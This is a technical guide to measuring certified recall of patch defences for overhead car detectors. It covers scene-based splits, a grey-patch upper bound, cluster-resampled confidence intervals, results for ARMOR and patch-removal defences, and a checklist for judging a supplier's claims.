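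## Measuring the guarantee and handling targets without one

A supplier can raise certified recall without improving the detector by testing with a smaller patch, testing on larger cars or using a more lenient definition of success. The evaluator should therefore set all three before running the defence.

### An evaluation procedure

1. Choose overhead images with a known ground sample distance. xView (0.30 m per pixel) and COWC (0.15 m) are suitable. DOTA mixes satellite and aerial images, so the evaluator has to establish the scale of each one. VisDrone has no common scale.
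2. Split the images by scene into training, validation and test sets, and choose all thresholds on the validation scenes.
3. Fix the largest patch in metres, convert it to pixels and add the margin for blur and resampling.
4. Run the complete defended system on the unpatched test images and record its precision and recall.
5. Run the grey-patch test described below.
6. Check every labelled object against every patch position that the threat model allows.
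7. Follow each guarantee through to the final output, including tile merging, duplicate removal and any limit on the number of boxes.
8. Report certified recall by target size in pixels, patch location and crowding, next to the precision and recall from step 4.

Splitting by scene matters because frames taken seconds apart on one flight are nearly identical. *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (2026) points out that a frame-by-frame split puts the same scene in both the training and test sets. The validation scenes are necessary because thresholds don't carry over well. Xiang and colleagues used a different rule for the confidence of masked boxes in each of their four combinations of detector and dataset (VOC or COCO).

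To certify a target, the evaluator must check every patch position, since checking only some of them gives an estimate. The work is manageable because an 8-pixel square can overlap the reference car's box in only 286 positions. With a masking defence, the evaluator also needs to run the detector only once per mask, save the boxes, and look up which masks cover the patch at each position.

The proof also assumes that the deployed detector returns the same boxes as the certified one for the same pixels. A supplier who compresses a certified detector to fit on a drone has to certify the compressed version.

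An average over all target sizes can be misleading. If a defence certifies 40% of cars that are 30 pixels long and 2% of cars that are 15 pixels long, a test set with equal numbers of both gives 21%, which is far from the rate for either size. *Experimental validation of UAV search and detection system in real wilderness environment* (2025) reports a drone's recall separately for each range of ground sample distance, and recall generally fell as each pixel covered more ground. Certified recall needs a similar breakdown. The evaluator should also state patch locations in metres from the vehicle, and can measure crowding by the distance to the nearest labelled neighbour.

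### The grey-patch ceiling

A certificate covers every possible patch content, including plain grey. If the system misses a car when a grey patch covers part of it, no valid certificate can exist for that car. Recall under grey patches is therefore an upper limit on certified recall, and anyone can measure it without understanding the proof.

The evaluator places a grey patch on one car and checks whether the system still finds the car. They repeat this at other positions and stop at the first miss. The share of labelled cars that the system finds every time, including in the unpatched image, is a ceiling on the share that can be certified. The unpatched image counts because an attacker may leave the pixels unchanged, so a car that the system misses without a patch can't be certified, even if the system finds it with a grey patch.

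Testing only some positions is safe here, because skipping one can only make the ceiling too high. With nine positions per car, an undefended detector at 19 milliseconds per pass needs about three minutes for 1,000 cars, so this is a quick test to run first. The ceiling isn't a strict limit for a defended system, because ObjectSeeker also runs on masked images and can find cars there that the plain detector misses. But if the plain detector loses most cars under a grey square, a masking defence built on it is unlikely to do much better, since its masks have to hide at least as much.

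To get a strict limit, the evaluator has to repeat the test on the defended system. With ObjectSeeker's default of 121 passes per image, this would take just under six hours for the same 1,000 cars. Certification may be faster, so the repeated test is mainly useful as an independent check on someone else's result.

The grey patch should fill the whole region that the certificate covers. At 0.30 m per pixel, covering a roof sheet at any angle takes an 8 × 8 pixel square, which can hide 48 of the reference car's 90 pixels. Black, white and asphalt-coloured patches are equally valid, and a car that the detector misses under any of them has no certificate.

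The grey-patch test also has to use the certificate's definition of success. If any "car" box that touches the car, or an alert, counts as a success for the certificate, it must also count in the test. A stricter test could put the supposed ceiling below a valid certified recall.

The following example uses invented numbers for a test set of 1,000 cars.

| Result | Cars | Share of all cars |
|---|---|---|
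| Labelled | 1,000 | 100% |
| Found without a patch | 820 | 82% |
| Also found with a grey patch at every position tried | 340 | 34% |
| Certified | 210 | 21% |

The 180 cars that the system misses without a patch stay in the denominator, so certified recall can't exceed 340 out of 1,000, or 34%. If a supplier claimed to have certified 380 of these cars against the same patch, at least 40 of the certificates would be wrong. Dividing 340 by only the 820 detected cars would raise the ceiling to 41%, and the supplier's claim of 38% would wrongly seem possible.

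Of the cars that pass the grey-patch test, 130 have no certificate. Some may be vulnerable to a more effective pattern, and for others the proof may be too weak. The evaluator can run attacks designed to beat the defence on these 130 alone. If the attacks hide 50 of them, the share of cars that no patch can hide lies between 21% and 29%.

A high ceiling doesn't mean certification will succeed. Most detectors would probably still find the reference car under a grey patch two pixels wide, but ObjectSeeker's default masks can't certify against a patch of that size.

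### How precise the result is

Each certificate is exact for its image. The statistical uncertainty is in how well the test images represent the scenes where the operator will use the system.

Cars in the same scene share a camera, lighting and background, so their results tend to be similar. A standard correction divides the number of cars by

*1 + (m − 1)ρ,*

where m is the number of cars per scene and ρ is the correlation between the results of two cars in the same scene. Suppose the 1,000 cars come from 20 scenes with 50 cars each, and ρ is 0.1. The divisor is 5.9, so the test set is worth about 170 independent cars. The 95% interval around a certified recall of 21% widens from about 2.5 percentage points on each side to about 6.

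The evaluator can avoid estimating ρ by resampling whole scenes. They draw 20 scenes at random from the 20 available, allowing repeats, and recalculate certified recall. They do this a few thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results gives the 95% confidence interval. With only 20 scenes, the interval is often too narrow, and adding scenes helps more than adding cars to the existing ones.

When resampling, the evaluator should also keep or drop repeated views of one vehicle, such as a hundred video frames of a parked car, together. If the same vehicle appears in several scenes, those scenes belong in one group. To compare two defences, the evaluator should use the same resampled scenes for both.

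### Why a new image has no certificate

ObjectSeeker's certification procedure needs a clean image and a hand-drawn box around each object. An operator may have neither for a new image. Xiang and colleagues therefore use the procedure only for evaluation and deploy the defence without it. The certification procedure in *PatchDEMUX* also needs the true labels.

The operator could use the detector's own boxes instead of hand-drawn ones. On a clean image, this could show which detected cars a patch could not have hidden. But a car that a patch has already hidden may leave no box to check.

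Adding more masks in the usual way doesn't solve the problem for images that already contain a patch. Zhou and colleagues explain that a defence designed for two patches would have to handle four to certify a patched image, and this requirement keeps growing. MRCert avoids the problem for classifiers but not for detectors.

Certified recall is also not the probability that an attack will fail, because attackers don't choose vehicles at random. If a defence certifies 90% of cars but never certifies dark cars on asphalt, an attacker can use a dark car. An operator worried about one type of vehicle needs the certified recall for that type, in the places where it is likely to appear.

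### The state of certification on overhead images

Literature searches up to December 2026 found no published patch certificate for a detector on DOTA, xView, VisDrone, COWC or a similar overhead dataset. One may exist, but the better-known studies of overhead detectors evaluate attacks or uncertified defences. For example, *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection* (2023) tests four patch attacks on detectors trained on DOTA.

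Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, describe certified defences as rare in object detection. Their comparison of defences for aerial car detection includes randomized smoothing, which can certify robustness to small changes spread across the whole image. A roof patch of random pixels cut this method's mean confidence from 0.91 to 0.46. A supplier could truthfully call such a system "certifiably robust" even though its certificate doesn't cover patches.

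The proofs developed on street-level photographs also hold for overhead images, because they don't depend on the camera's viewpoint or the object's size, but the percentages don't carry over. ObjectSeeker's over-patch result on VOC is neither an upper nor a lower limit for a roof sheet on a small car, because the objects, the patch and the number of visible pixels all differ. Small objects and over-patches will probably still be difficult in overhead images, since much of the difficulty comes from the spacing and size of the masks.

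An evaluator could use COWC to test the effect of target size directly. They could certify the same cars at 0.15 m per pixel and again after downsampling the images to 0.30 m per pixel, keeping the patch the same size in metres. Since the viewpoint and vehicles would not change, the difference between the two results would show how much the guarantee depends on pixel count.

### Trained defences for uncertified targets

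For vehicles without a certificate, the operator can still make attacks harder. ARMOR, a training method for when only a few hundred labelled images from a site are available, fine-tunes a detector first on ordinary images, then on images with everything outside the labelled boxes blacked out, and finally on a mixture of both. In every stage, it adds a patch of random pixels to the middle of each car. Stopping after the second stage caused many false detections, which the final stage largely removed.

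Wang and colleagues tested a YOLOv3 detector on Du and colleagues' side-street images and on drone images of a car park. They optimised the transfer patch against the undefended detector, and each defence-aware patch against the trained detector it was used to attack. The table shows the mean confidence for labelled cars.

| Scene | Patch | Undefended | Ordinary fine-tuning | ARMOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
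| Side street | None | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Side street | Transfer | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| Side street | Transfer, printed | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Side street | Defence-aware | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.62 |
| Car park | None | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Car park | Transfer | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Car park | Defence-aware | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.71 |

On the side street, the other defences scored between 0.31 and 0.48 against the transfer patch and between 0.14 and 0.30 against the defence-aware patch. The defence-aware test was easier for them than for ARMOR, because the patch was made for the underlying fine-tuned detector without accounting for the added defence.

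These are good results, but a better attack can lower them. Wang and colleagues tried five changes to their defence-aware attack. Starting the optimisation from a random pattern instead of the transfer patch reduced ARMOR's mean confidence from 0.62 to 0.48, just below the usual detection threshold of 0.5. An attacker could combine several such changes or find others.

The attacks also covered only part of what a certificate must cover. Each used one pattern for all cars, but an attacker could tailor a pattern to a single view, which made a large difference in Shrestha and colleagues' tests. For patches on the ground, Wang and colleagues used only an existing transfer patch, against which ARMOR scored 0.78. They did not create a defence-aware version because it would have taken over 600 times as much computation as one for the roof.

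Mean confidence doesn't show how many cars the detector misses. Under the original defence-aware attack, ARMOR's scores had a mean of 0.62 and a standard deviation of 0.20. If the scores followed a normal distribution, about a quarter of the cars would score below 0.5.

Average precision can mislead in the opposite direction. The detector with ordinary fine-tuning kept an average precision of 0.95 under the defence-aware attack, even though its mean confidence was 0.14. Average precision combines results from all thresholds, and most cars apparently still scored higher than the background. An operator using a threshold of 0.5 would miss most of the cars but might find them again with a much lower threshold, at least on that street. Evaluators should therefore report recall at the threshold the operator will use.

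The side-street test set was also small, with only the last 63 of 843 images from one video feed. The first 780 were the training set. This split is reasonable for a detector that will watch the same street, but it gives little evidence about performance elsewhere. Conditions missing from the training images can also reduce performance when there is no patch. On motion-blurred model cars without a patch, ARMOR's mean confidence was 0.65, compared with 0.95 for ordinary fine-tuning.

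Training the detector with ARMOR might also raise ObjectSeeker's certified recall. ObjectSeeker can use any detector, and ARMOR trains on partly covered cars with blank surroundings, which resemble ObjectSeeker's masked images. Wang and colleagues did not test this combination.

### Defences that find and remove patches

Another approach is to locate the patch, remove it and fill the gap before running the detector. *A Cascade Defense Method for Multidomain Adversarial Attacks under Remote Sensing Detection* (2022) does this for tanks in satellite images. It looks for sharp colour changes to locate the patch, fills the removed area using a neural network, and trains the detector on tanks with randomly erased areas.

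With YOLOv3, recall was 76.9% without a patch, 0% with one and 75.7% once the defence had removed it. The corresponding figures for YOLOv4 were 98.1%, 0% and 96.3%, but these used an IoU threshold of 0.2 instead of 0.5. The test patches targeted only the detectors, and an attacker who knew about the defence could try a smoother pattern. The paper argues that a patch has to be conspicuous to work from far above, but a certificate can't rely on that assumption about attackers.

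In an example from Wang and colleagues, another removal defence, PAD, found only one of two smooth roof patches, and the detector still missed the car whose patch PAD had masked.

IQT's *The Promises and Perils of Adversarial Camouflage* describes a detector trained to find adversarial patches. The researchers placed ten existing patches on 1,667 pieces of satellite images from the RarePlanes dataset and reserved a fifth for validation. Because the validation images contained the same ten designs, the results can't show whether the detector would recognise a new one.

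The defence that locates patches most accurately may not protect the target best. In Zheng and colleagues' pedestrian benchmark, NAPGuard located patches best, but NutNet protected people best. Averages over many attacks can also hide weaknesses. PAD and NutNet had almost the same mean average precision over all attacks and detectors (76.1% and 76.5%), but their worst results were 41.0% and 55.8%. An operator comparing uncertified defences should ask for the worst result as well as the mean.

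### Checklist for a supplier's claim

1. Does the certificate cover patches? A certificate for small changes across the whole image doesn't.
2. What are the patch's maximum size in metres, its shapes and angles, the number of patches and their permitted places? A percentage of the image is not enough.
3. For what range of ground sample distances does the claim hold, and does the patch's width in pixels include blur, resampling and compression?
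4. What counts as success: an alert, a box that touches the vehicle, or a box that fits it? If touching is enough, is there a limit on the size of the box?
5. Does the written proof cover the exact decision rule in the product, including tiling, merging and limits on the number of boxes?
6. Did the supplier check every patch position, or only a sample?
7. Does the denominator include vehicles that the system misses without a patch?
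8. What is certified recall for vehicles of the operator's size in pixels, with the patch on the roof and with other vehicles nearby?
9. Is certified recall below the grey-patch ceiling for the same system, patch and definition of success? The operator can run this test without the supplier's help.
10. What are precision, recall and the false alert rate on unpatched images, at the same settings?
11. How many separate scenes and vehicles did the test include, and did any of them also appear in training?
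12. Does the supplier claim to certify new images? If so, the proof has to work without labels and allow for a patch that is already in the image.
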